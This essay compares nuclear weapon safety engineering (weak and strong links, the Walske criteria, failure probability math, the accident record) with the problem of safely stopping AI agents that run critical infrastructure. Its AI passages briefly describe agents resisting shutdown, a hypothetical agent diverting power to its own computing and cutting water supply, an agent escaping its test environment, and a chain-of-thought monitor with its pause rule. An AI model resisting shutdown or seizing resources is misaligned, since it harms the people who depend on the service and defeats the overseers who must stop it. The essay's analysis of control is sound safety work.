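# Whether deployed AI agents have a safe state to fail into, as nuclear weapons do

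## What a safe state is, and why weapons and AI agents are compared

A safe state is a condition in which a system does no unacceptable harm for as long as it stays there. A modern US nuclear warhead has one. If a bomber carrying the warhead crashes and burns, the fire should leave the warhead useless. Its owners can accept losing a weapon if that prevents a nuclear explosion. It is less clear whether an AI agent has a safe state. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it carry out tasks with many steps and little supervision, and other people may depend on its work continuing. If an operator halts an agent that is balancing a power grid, supply and demand still have to match from one second to the next. Halting an agent partway through settling payments leaves some transfers made and others not.

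The comparison matters in practice because agents are moving into work of this kind. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) reports that organizations increasingly build agentic systems into mission-critical environments. US policymakers have responded with proposals for AI "kill switches", which *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines as means of rapidly shutting down processes that seem to be contributing to an ongoing harm. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Whether such a switch helps depends on the condition of the agent, and of everything that relied on it, after the shutdown.

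### The argument from nuclear weapons

The optimistic argument is that if engineers could keep the most destructive devices ever built from going off by accident, they can make other dangerous technologies manageable too, including AI. Aircraft carrying nuclear bombs have crashed, burned and broken up in the air. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 accidents over more than sixty years in which a weapon's high explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material contaminated the surroundings, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation.

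Donnell, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, writes only about weapons. Others make the comparison with AI, often in online discussions of AI risk, where they cite nuclear safety as evidence that institutions will pay for precautions and that particular technical measures can matter a great deal. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a Brookings commentary, appeals to the same precedent more formally. It calls for safeguards on agentic AI modeled on aviation and nuclear safety: stress tests before deployment, incident reporting, liability rules, licenses for high-risk models and international coordination.

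The same commentary also gives a reason to doubt the analogy. According to it, nuclear safety protocols work because radioactive materials "stay put", whereas AI capabilities replicate around the world in seconds. This objection concerns containment, but the analogy has another weakness. A warhead that stays put in its silo can still detonate. People are protected in an accident because the warhead becomes inert, meaning it cannot detonate whatever signals or energy reach it. An agent confined to a single server, with no copies elsewhere, may still be keeping a grid stable, so making it inert could cause harm.

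*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal scholar's study of how societies interrupt dangerous activities, comes closer to the point. Perez observes that the law has always assumed that "machines stay inert", and that agentic AI breaks this assumption because a capable agent may resist being stopped. Such resistance is the subject of the shutdown problem (how to design a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown). But Perez also describes a scenario in which the halt works and the harm continues. An agent in charge of energy allocation diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Operators halt the agent, but the plants stay down, capacity returns only over days, and the population has no other supply in the meantime.

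The objection to the optimistic argument is that nuclear engineers could make a weapon safe by letting it stop working, an option that the designers of agents may lack. More than forty years before Donnell wrote, Sandia recognized that it could assure safety if, at some level of severity, the weapon could no longer work. A safety record that relies on this option is good evidence about technologies that can fail into a harmless state, but much weaker evidence about those that can't.

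Nuclear weapon designers face the always/never dilemma: a weapon must always work when its commanders properly order it to, and must never detonate otherwise. Donnell states both demands, requiring safety in any accident alongside "exceptionally high reliability" in authorized use. The demands are easier to reconcile because they apply in different circumstances. In what the designers call an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash, they still expect the weapon to be safe but no longer expect it to be fully reliable. They thus accept less reliability for the sake of safety when safety is hardest to guarantee. The operator of an AI agent in critical infrastructure faces a similar pair of demands, to keep the service running and to prevent the agent from doing damage, but often cannot relax the first in an emergency, because a loss of power or water is itself one of the harms the operator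 has to prevent.

### How different machines stop

Ordinary engineering offers several cases between weapons and agents. An escalator is about as safe when stopped as everyday machinery gets, because people can still use it as a staircase. Anyone can press the red button to stop it, which usually helps the riders, but an abrupt stop can throw people forward and injure them. For routine halts, the Washington transit authority's escalators used a "glide stop" that slowed the steps to rest within 60 inches. The authority long avoided publicizing the emergency buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and hurt riders.

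A chemical plant has a safe state too, but operators have to reach it by taking steps in the right order. The running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, so cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was meant to avoid. As Perez describes, trained operators therefore follow written sequences, with an automatic backup layer of sensors, logic and valves that drives the process to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold.

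A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. Shutdown ends the chain reaction, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep giving off heat, known as decay heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) lists decay heat among the hazards inherent in nuclear power. It adds that eliminating all such hazards appears impossible in a reactor of practical size, so it advises against calling any whole power plant "inherently safe".

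An aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, because it had concluded that the aircraft was too dangerous to fly. The order took effect immediately, but the agency still had to let planes already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

Machine builders have standard terms for abrupt and controlled stops. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines a category 0 stop as the immediate removal of power. In a category 1 stop, the machine loses power only after it has come to rest. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from the manual of an industrial robot arm, explains that the arm may leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can, but continues along the path in a category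 1 stop until it stands still. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped, and wenglor's *Stop Category*, a vendor's reference page, says it can't be used for emergencies.

Both stops that machine builders may use in an emergency end with the power off, which makes sense only if an unpowered machine is safe. The controlled stop requires the drives and the controller to keep working until the arm is at rest, so the robot manual prescribes the cruder category 0 stop when a safety-related part of the control system has a fault. The operator of an AI agent has a comparable choice. The operator can kill the agent's process, or tell the agent to complete or reverse its current step and then stop. The second option may leave less disorder, but it relies on good behavior from an agent that the operator has just decided not to trust.

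Engineers use three further terms for these differences. A fail-safe system is designed so that a failure puts it into a safe state. Under the IAEA glossary's definition, the failure must lead to safety directly, so a system that becomes safe only because a backup switches on does not qualify. In 2017 attackers planted malware called Triton in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers went into a failed safe state and shut the process down, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. Fail-operational systems keep working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. Flight controls must be fail-operational. Graceful degradation means losing function in planned steps while keeping the most important service.

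Official advice on AI in infrastructure tends not to distinguish between these terms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), written with agencies from the United States and several other countries, covers the computers that run physical equipment. It tells operators to let AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations" and to install "failsafe mechanisms" that revert to traditional automation or manual control. By the IAEA's test, reverting to manual control is graceful degradation, not fail-safe. It protects people only if the older automation still works or someone competent is at the controls. The guidance also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, so these agencies would rather not have an agent balance a grid by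 itself.

### Four conditions for a safe default

A system may have a safe state and still need skill, luck or working equipment to get there. Nuclear weapon designers want more than that. They want a safe default, a safe state that the system reaches by itself when things go wrong. Four conditions make up the idea:

1. The system reaches the state without anything having to work correctly.
2. The state persists without further action.
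3. Remaining in the state is harmless.
4. The state is the right one in every accident, so that nobody has to diagnose the accident first.

According to the IAEA glossary, a component that moves from normal operation to a safety function needs a signal to start the change, a force to carry it out and the means to continue afterwards. A component is passive when it supplies all three itself, without outside power or instructions. Passive parts can break, so no real device meets the condition absolutely, but a weak link, a weapon part that fails predictably and irreversibly in an accident, comes close because it relies on properties such as a material's melting point. OpenAI's present arrangements for its agents, as Axios describes them, are far from passive. An AI monitor reads an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning that the model produces as it works, and alerts staff when something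 looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule sensibly favors stopping, but it works only if the monitor detects the danger, the alert reaches staff and the pause takes effect. If the monitor misses the danger, the agent keeps running.

A safe state has to last, which is easy to overlook when a machine has stopped. In July 2013 a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept supplied. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. The train had been stationary for hours, but never in a state that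 would last. Reactor engineers measure how long a safe state lasts by the grace period, the time a plant stays safe with no action by its staff.

Whether remaining in a state is harmless depends on which harms count. The weapons standard concerns nuclear detonation. The bomber crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 caused no nuclear explosion but spread significant radioactive contamination, and a designer who counted contamination as unacceptable could not call those outcomes safe. Contamination aside, a dead warhead can lie where it fell without the danger of a nuclear explosion growing over time. A halted agent may be just as passive while harm accumulates among those who needed its work. An agent that drafts emails can stay off for a week with little harm, but the desalination plants in Perez's scenario cannot.

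The last condition is the most demanding. Donnell asks for a weapon that is safe "regardless of the accident scenario", including scenarios the designers never considered. According to the IAEA glossary, however, "fail-safe" has meaning only for a stated kind of failure, since a system can fail safely in one way and dangerously in another. A warhead can meet Donnell's standard because it should stop working in every accident. When the right response depends on the accident, someone has to work out what is happening, and may get it wrong. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensate. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

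Feldgoise and colleagues describe AI kill switches that responders can use only after finding where an incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention. Blocking an internet address may be enough against a malicious customer, while an agent that has escaped its test environment may require several broader measures at once. A blunter stop, such as cutting power to a whole data center, avoids some of this diagnosis but also halts every other agent running there, including any whose work is unsafe to interrupt.

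## How a weak link makes a weapon inert

The first American nuclear weapons needed no weak link because they stayed incomplete until shortly before use. Crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb and often inserted it in the aircraft on the way to the target. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety", since the weapon did not physically exist until someone assembled it. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the nuclear material inside during manufacture. Sealed weapons were easier to maintain, were ready at once and could be carried on missiles, where nobody can insert a capsule in flight. But they were also complete, and so able to detonate, through years of storage, transport and alert duty.

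Designers at first expected an accident to disable a nuclear weapon by melting soldered joints and breaking the circuits, or by causing a short circuit to ground that would leave a dud. In the late 1960s Sandia's engineers began to test these assumptions and found them false. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a "burned board room" where they showed the evidence to managers and visiting defense officials. Circuit boards could melt and short to new places, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact could force a safety switch closed. Plummer and Greenwood wrote that designers had been relying on the accident to make a safety device out of charred insulation and melted solder. Engineers now use a weak link instead, which is a part they choose in advance and build to break first.

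### The numbers a design has to meet

Until 1968, US agencies had no shared definition of a safe weapon, not even a numerical one. Some calculated the chance that an accident would cause a detonation, while others multiplied that by the chance of an accident. A stated probability might refer to one weapon or to all of them, and to a year or a lifetime. Weaver describes an early Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs.

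Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, settled the matter in a letter of 14 March 1968 to the Atomic Energy Commission. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes its two limits, now known as the Walske criteria:

- In normal environments, meaning the storage and operating conditions in which a weapon should stay fully reliable, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
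- In abnormal environments, such as a crash or a fire, it may not exceed one in a million per weapon per accident.

A detonation counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The current order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), keeps both probabilities.

The accident limit caps the chance of a nuclear detonation once an accident has happened, so flying fewer bombers doesn't help meet it. If a thousand weapons that only just met the limit each went through an accident, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would be about one in a thousand. Both limits apply only until the weapon receives the signals that enable it for use. The U.S. Department of Energy also concedes in its order that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee.

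### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's engineers try to meet these limits with three principles, which they call the three I's.

Isolation keeps energy away from the parts that a nuclear detonation requires. Designers enclose those parts in an exclusion region, a space inside a barrier that blocks electricity and other forms of energy. A perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe, as Plummer and Greenwood observe, but also useless, because energy has to enter the region for the weapon to fire. Designers therefore build the barrier with a strong link, a rugged switch that blocks energy until it receives a special signal. Marcus Craig, a Sandia manager interviewed in Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, compares strong links to the doors of a vault. Strong links are mechanical because mechanical parts are highly predictable in an accident. A weapon generally has two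 strong links of different types in series.

Incompatibility means that the signal that opens the vault must be one an accident is very unlikely to produce. Wolfgang rules out 440-volt three-phase electricity, for instance, because it is a common commercial supply. Sandia uses a unique signal, a long pattern of events of two kinds. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, gives a 24-event example that begins A, B, B, B, B, A. There are about 16.8 million possible patterns of that length, but an accident would not be equally likely to produce each one. A damaged circuit might well produce a steady or repetitive signal, so engineers analyze how closely each pattern resembles naturally occurring signals. Most strong links also lock after a single wrong event, and further signals can neither open nor reset them.

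The weapon must not contain the pattern either, because a fault could then release it from within. The crew supplies the pattern when they deliberately arm the weapon. In *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, Brewer (2014) suggests checking for this by asking which parts engineers would have to modify if they changed the signal. Any such part may hold some of the information that only a person should supply.

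The third principle, inoperability, is needed because every barrier fails at some level of heat or force. Before that point, a part the weapon needs to detonate, called the weak link, has to stop working permanently. It is commonly a capacitor, which stores the electrical energy for firing the detonators and is made with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel head does.

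Sandia's standard of assured safety combines these principles. Donnell defines it as isolating the critical parts of an operable weapon from compatible energy "until after the weapon becomes irreversibly inoperable". A weapon can thus be safe because it is isolated or because it is inert, and the standard requires the isolation to last until the weapon is inert.

### One fire, step by step

Donnell's slides give a simple example with a capacitor that fails at 300 °F (149 °C) and a strong link that fails at 1,100 °F (593 °C). Suppose jet fuel burns around a weapon containing both.

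At the start of the fire, the weapon is fully operable and is safe only because the strong link keeps energy out of the exclusion region. As the fire spreads, insulation chars and wires come into contact. Current from the aircraft may reach circuits it was never meant to reach, including the terminals of the strong link. The strong link blocks it because a steady voltage is not the unique signal.

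When the capacitor reaches 149 °C, its material melts and it can no longer store the charge that fires the detonators. The weapon is now inert, so even the correct unique signal from an authorized crew would not produce a nuclear detonation. The strong link is still more than 400 °C below its failure temperature and still blocking energy, so for a while the weapon is both isolated and inert.

If the fire continues, the strong link may eventually reach 593 °C and let current through, but the firing system can no longer fire because its capacitor has failed. The capacitor does not recover when the wreck cools. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, call "weak link failure" an oxymoron, since the part works as a safety device by failing as a capacitor.

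If a smaller fire goes out when the capacitor has reached only 100 °C, the weapon remains operable and the recovery team has to treat it that way. The same is true if a power line falls on a weapon without starting a fire. In Wolfgang's account of that accident, the weak link stays intact and the two strong links provide all the protection.

A melted capacitor does not block every route to an explosion. Heat or impact can directly set off the high explosive around the nuclear material. Brewer (2018) calls this a "back door" scenario in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*. Designers address it through the shape and materials of the nuclear assembly, which must be one-point safe. This means that if the explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The explosive can still scatter radioactive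 material.

### The race between the links

In a fire, the design works as intended only if the weak link fails before the strong link does. Sandia's engineers call this the thermal race. Wolfgang compares it to asking whether an ice cream bar or a steel combination lock will melt first, but individual parts vary, and the heat may not reach both links equally.

Helton and colleagues calculate the chance that the strong link fails before the weak link, which they call the probability of loss of assured safety. This differs from the chance of a nuclear detonation, because a weapon that has lost its guaranteed protection still detonates only if the right kind of energy then reaches the right parts.

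For one weak link and one strong link that fail independently, the calculation is short. Let F_S(t) be the chance that the strong link has failed by time t, and let f_W(t) be the density of the weak link's failure time, so that f_W(t) dt is the chance that the weak link fails in the brief interval dt around t. The strong link has lost its protective role too early if it has already failed at that moment. Multiplying the two chances and adding up over the whole fire gives

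P(strong link fails first) = ∫ F_S(t) f_W(t) dt.

Helton and colleagues trace this form to their late colleague Mike Bohn and point out a flaw in it. It counts only cases in which the weak link eventually fails, so it leaves out the most dangerous outcome, in which a fire destroys the strong link and burns out before the weak link melts. When that outcome is possible, the formula gives too low a figure. Their own version avoids the error by adding up the chance that the weak link is still intact at each time the strong link might fail.

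Suppose, for illustration, that weak links fail at 200 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 15 °C, and strong links at 300 °C, with a standard deviation of 25 °C. Both failure temperatures follow the normal distribution, and the fire heats both parts equally until both have failed. The timing then doesn't matter, because the part with the lower failure temperature always fails first. The gap between the two temperatures averages 100 °C, with a standard deviation of √(15² + 25²), or about 29 °C. The strong link fails first only if the gap is below zero, which is 3.43 standard deviations below the average. The chance of that is about 3 in 10,000.

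The average gap has to be 4.75 standard deviations, or about 139 °C, to reach a risk of one in a million. This modest increase in the gap would make the design 300 times safer if the assumption about the extremes of the distribution is right. But if one capacitor in 10,000 came from a bad batch that melted above 400 °C, the risk would stay near one in 10,000 however carefully the designers had chosen the average gap.

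Uneven heating raises the risk more. If a jet of flame held the strong link 60 °C hotter than the weak link throughout, the invented 139 °C gap would shrink to an effective 79 °C, and the chance of the strong link failing first would rise from one in a million to more than 3 in 1,000. Helton and colleagues give a more realistic illustration, in which the weak link fails at 310 °C on average and the strong link at 560 °C. Under equal heating, the chance of the strong link failing first would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. They assume instead that the strong link heats faster, reaching 560 °C when the weak link is at only about 380 °C, which raises the chance to 1.5 in 100,000.

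Designers therefore try to put the two links side by side, so that both are exposed to the same fire. Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of strong links, the capacitor was not always close by, so a local hot spot could compromise the strong link before the capacitor failed. One later design eliminated the distance. A small explosive pellet had to move into line before the detonator could set off the main charge, and the same pellet served as the thermal weak link. A wide gap between failure temperatures also helps. The 444 °C gap in Donnell's example leaves far more room for uneven heating than the invented 139 °C.

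With the invented numbers above and a single weak link, one strong link fails too early in about 3 of every 10,000 fires, and two strong links both do so in about 1 of every 600,000. The pair therefore misses a one-in-a-million target. Squaring the risk for one strong link would give about 1 in 11 million, understate the risk by a factor of about 18, and lead a designer to believe that the pair met the target comfortably.

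The error arises because both strong links depend on the same weak link failing first. If that weak link is unusually heat-resistant, it is likely to outlast both of them. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems* (Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry, 2013) uses a test case in which all the links have identical properties, so every order of failure is equally likely. With one strong link and one weak link, the strong link fails first half the time. With two strong links, both fail before the weak link only if the weak link fails last of the three, which has a chance of 1/3, rather than the 1/4 obtained by multiplying 1/2 by 1/2. If the weapon needs both strong links to hold, adding the second increases the risk from 1/2 to 2/3, the chance that at least one strong link fails before the weak link.

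For larger numbers of links, Helton and colleagues take each strong link in turn as the last to fail. They multiply the chance that all the others have already failed by the chance that every weak link is still intact, then add up the results over time. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, 2022) extends the method to links that first degrade and then fail after a delay.

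Squaring would be right if each strong link had its own weak link and the two races were independent. Plummer and Greenwood call separate weak links desirable but say that lack of space, among other difficulties, sometimes rules them out. Even with separate weak links, the races would not be independent, because both take place in the same fire.

### Why Sandia does not rely on tests

Sandia cannot estimate the rate of a one-in-a-million event by testing a large sample, as a light bulb manufacturer can with bulb failures. Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 percent confidence that one safety subsystem meets a limit of one in a thousand, and only under one set of conditions. By the same arithmetic, a limit of one in a million would take about 700,000 tests. Many of these tests would destroy the hardware, and Wolfgang notes that they would require more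 parts than were ever produced for the weapons themselves.

More money would not solve the problem. Donnell writes that it is "impossible to test-in safety", partly because nobody can list all the accidents that might occur. Fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order. Even a thousand successful fire tests provide little evidence of how a weapon will behave if a crash crushes it before the fire starts.

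Sandia's case rests instead on what its engineers call first principles, meaning physical properties such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength. Engineers can predict that a material will melt once it is hot enough without knowing how the fire began. They also use tests to check parts and calibrate computer models, but the tests support the physical argument and do not replace it. The factory has to build what the engineers analyzed, so Sandia places special controls on the design, materials and manufacture of every feature that safety depends on. A separate department, with its own funding and managers, challenges the designers' claims.

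Engineers get from physical properties to one in a million by aiming for two subsystems that each fail no more than once in a thousand accidents and multiplying the two figures. A third subsystem, for normal conditions, brings the total to one in a billion. As with the two strong links, the multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. Brewer describes how a single lightning strike might short-circuit one part, melt another and drive a third into an unsafe position. Designers make such shared failures less likely by using different materials, mechanisms and forms of energy. With so little data, engineers have to judge whether the subsystems are independent, and Brewer warns that people tend to overestimate independence.

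Sandia's Brewer says that nuclear safety is "asserted" on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore a design requirement backed by a strong argument, not a measured failure rate. The argument for the weak link is stronger than the argument for that figure, because it depends on a large difference between melting points, while the figure also depends on independence.

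### Why the method suits a weapon

The method works because the designers have one outcome to rule out, a nuclear yield above a stated threshold, and they know which parts must work together to produce it. Donnell calls a part detonation-critical if making it inoperable precludes a nuclear detonation. Disabling any one of these parts is enough, so the designers can choose the one whose failure they can best predict.

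Donnell's slides present assured safety as a general idea and list a nuclear reactor, a hydroelectric dam and an electrical grid as other systems that might have it. The definition applies easily to these systems, but the weak link does not. Engineers can design a grid to shed load or split into sections, but a grid has no single component that makes it safe by melting.

A weapon also sits idle for almost all its life, so losing it suddenly in a fire interrupts no service. Safety features can make a weapon less reliable, because each extra part on the firing path can fail in authorized use. Weaver recounts that when Sandia's engineers proposed additional safety switches for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that they would hurt reliability. But such a failure matters only when someone wants to use the weapon.

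### The weak link as a safe default

The weak link nearly meets the first of the four conditions for a safe default, that nothing should have to work correctly. The capacitor needs no sensor, power supply or command to fail, because the heat that threatens the strong link also melts the capacitor. The design still requires that the strong links hold until the capacitor fails, and that the factory used the right materials. Similarly, an AI agent's permission that expires unless someone renews it needs no stop command, but the system that checks the permission still has to work.

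A melted capacitor stays melted, so the weapon remains inert. Isolation, however, lasts only as long as the barrier and the strong links do, so a weapon that has survived an accident intact still needs careful handling.

The inert state protects only against a nuclear detonation through the firing system. The weak link does not make the high explosive or the radioactive material any safer.

A weapon should be inert in every accident, but a weak link makes it inert only if the accident causes that link to fail. A capacitor that melts at 149 °C won't melt in a crash without a fire, so the strong links have to protect the weapon. Weaver says a modern weapon typically has at least a thermal weak link, and that Sandia's approach also encourages weak links that fail under impact or crushing.

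## What the accident and stockpile record shows

According to Plummer and Greenwood, the 32 nuclear weapon accidents in the official US count all took place between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear explosion. The Defense Department's definition of an accident includes burned, broken, jettisoned and lost weapons, as well as events that only imply a public hazard.

In the first of the 32 accidents, in February 1950, the crew of a failing B-36 bomber dropped their bomb over the Pacific before bailing out. Weapons of that period still had separate nuclear capsules. Weaver points out that the early accidents were therefore frequent but carried no risk of a nuclear detonation.

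A much longer list of lesser mishaps, from the Department of Defense (2023) and posted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, runs to 225 pages. In one entry, an assembler checking a weapon's arming wires slipped and pulled them out, which started the timing sequence. The assembler then pushed the switches back in, but this removed a voltage that had been holding the firing circuit off, and the wires that set off the detonators fired.

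### Four accidents

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two nuclear bombs aboard. It was flying airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. One bomb fell freely and broke apart. The other descended by parachute, much as it would have in an attack, and landed with little damage.

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the case in a 1969 memo that Weaver quotes. The second bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth was a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe". Jones added that shorted wires or human error had left this switch enabled on other weapons that crews flew. The Goldsboro bomb was therefore a largely intact weapon that only one switch, of a fallible type, kept from detonating. Donnell concludes that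 a bomb goes through essentially the same fall whether its crew releases it or the aircraft loses it. Sensors that detect a fall cannot distinguish the two cases, so Sandia introduced the unique signal.

On 8 December 1964, a B-58 bomber at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana turned onto an icy runway behind another aircraft, whose jet blast helped push it off the taxiway. The bomber hit a concrete manhole box and caught fire. Parts of the five nuclear weapons on board burned, and the contamination stayed close to the wreck. Wolfgang stresses that the weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. The fire may well have ruined the firing circuits before anything could trigger them, but no one had designed the weapons to fail in that order.

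The other two accidents spread plutonium well beyond the wreckage. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker near Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bomber's four weapons went off when they hit the ground. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed its four weapons. Crews spent four months on the clean-up and removed 237,000 cubic feet (about 6,700 cubic meters) of ice, snow, water and debris.

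A weak link would not have prevented either release. How far the plutonium spreads depends mainly on whether the explosive detonates. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by three physicists led by Sidney Drell, estimates that an explosion in one typical warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometers, compared with about one for a fire. An explosion turns much more of the plutonium into particles small enough to inhale than a fire does. Published cost estimates for cleaning up the larger area started at around half a billion dollars.

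Preventing plutonium dispersal takes different hardware. Insensitive high explosive rarely detonates in a crash or fire, and a fire-resistant pit holds molten plutonium inside a metal shell. The shell can survive burning jet fuel for several hours, but it may fail in the hotter fire of missile propellant and is useless if the explosive detonates. Insensitive explosive also has only about two-thirds as much energy by weight as conventional explosive. Using it in the Trident II submarine missile would have meant giving up some explosive yield, perhaps 10 percent of the missile's range, or one of its eight warheads. Officials chose the conventional explosive in 1983. As of 1990, a quarter of the stockpile had insensitive explosive, and plutonium dispersal still had no numerical limit like the one for nuclear yield.

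### When weak links entered service

Sandia developed its system of strong and weak links in 1972, and the first weapon to carry it, the B61-5 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977. The last of the four accidents had happened nine years before that.

Older designs stayed in service for a long time. The Drell panel found that 52 percent of US weapons had the new safety system in 1990. A presidential task group had already called it "distressing" that the government began modifying existing weapons only in 1984, although engineers had identified how to do it in 1973. Safety specialists had worried about the warhead of one short-range missile since 1974, but bombers on alert carried it until June 1990.

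Not every new weapon got the system, either. Kidder (1991), in *Report to Congress*, graded each US warhead from A to D. A D meant the warhead had no modern electrical isolation, insensitive explosive or fire-resistant pit. One D-graded warhead, for the Lance battlefield missile, entered the stockpile in 1981. Plummer and Greenwood reported in 1998 that the oldest weapons still had no strong links that required a unique signal.

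Only one accident on the official list happened after 1977. In September 1980, a repairman in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which fell about seventy feet and punctured a fuel tank. About eight hours later the fuel vapor exploded, killing one person and throwing the missile out of the silo. The warhead, a design from the early 1960s without the new system, landed intact.

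None of the 32 accidents appears to have involved a weapon with a modern weak link, and later incidents have not tested one either. In 2008, a maintenance crew at a Minuteman III silo in Wyoming found that an unnoticed fire had burned through cables leading to the missile five days earlier, but the heat did not damage the warhead. The accident record therefore does not show how well modern weak links work in an accident.

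### Design, luck and fewer flights

Even for the older weapons, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion are almost no evidence that the risk was as low as Walske's limit of one in a million per accident. If the chance of a nuclear detonation had been one in a hundred in each accident, ten thousand times that limit, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would still have been 0.99³², or about 72 percent. A risk of one in ten would have left only a 3 percent chance of a clean record, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. The evidence is weaker still because the nuclear material was not in the bomb in some of the accidents.

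In the late 1960s, Sandia's own safety group similarly held that too few weapons had been through accidents to support meaningful statistics. Weaver repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's remark about the space shuttle *Challenger*, that surviving the first shot at Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

Several things other than weak links helped prevent nuclear detonations in accidents. At Palomares, where the bombs were B28s, one-point safety probably did so. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) recounts that soon after the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958, scientists realized that the B28 might not be one-point safe. Production slowed drastically until they could switch to a safer design, which was possible only because an earlier test had supplied the data.

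The military also exposed weapons to less danger, ending airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. Kidder found that 84 percent of the accidents had involved aircraft, while the Minuteman missile had one potentially serious accident in 28 years and the Navy's submarine missiles had none. On the official list, Damascus is the only accident after 1968. Accidents had become rare almost a decade before the first weak link entered service, so weak links cannot explain the decline in accidents.

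Sandia's engineers and their critics interpret this history differently. Donnell emphasizes that not even a partial nuclear detonation occurred "despite extreme environmental conditions", and treats the accidents as lessons that led to a sounder design. Eric Schlosser, the journalist whose book *Command and Control* (2013) recounts the Damascus accident, gives luck much more of the credit and calls the arsenal's safety an illusion. The Drell panel commended the military's record but warned that a system could be successful "and lucky", and that success must not lead to complacency. At the time, new three-dimensional simulations had just shown that some warheads in the stockpile were more likely to detonate by accident than their designers had believed.

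Schlosser's argument is stronger for the years before 1977. At Goldsboro, the outcome depended on the position of one switch that was known to fail. But luck in 1961 is not evidence against a weapon designed in 1980, because Sandia bases its case for the newer weapons on melting points, not on the accident record. Some critics accept that case. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a brief for an activist group that opposed spending on new designs, Mello (1995) describes the weapons then due to remain in the arsenal as "fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion", but insists that some risk of scattering plutonium will always remain.

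The 32 accidents do not prove that an engineered safe state works, because older weapons survived them for other reasons. The engineering analysis is better evidence for the optimistic argument about AI.

### The Polaris duds

A design that fails toward safety will sometimes fail when its owners want it to work. The clearest case is the W47, the warhead of the Navy's Polaris submarine missiles. The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 began before its designers at Lawrence Livermore had made it one-point safe, and kept them from running the tests they needed, so they fitted a mechanical safing device that prevented a nuclear yield until it had completed an arming operation.

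Such a device goes further than a weak link because it also keeps the weapon inert in ordinary storage, and the weapon cannot detonate unless the device works correctly. In many of the W47 warheads that inspectors sampled, chemical corrosion stopped the mechanism from completing its operation. Miller and colleagues report that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was growing as the warheads aged.

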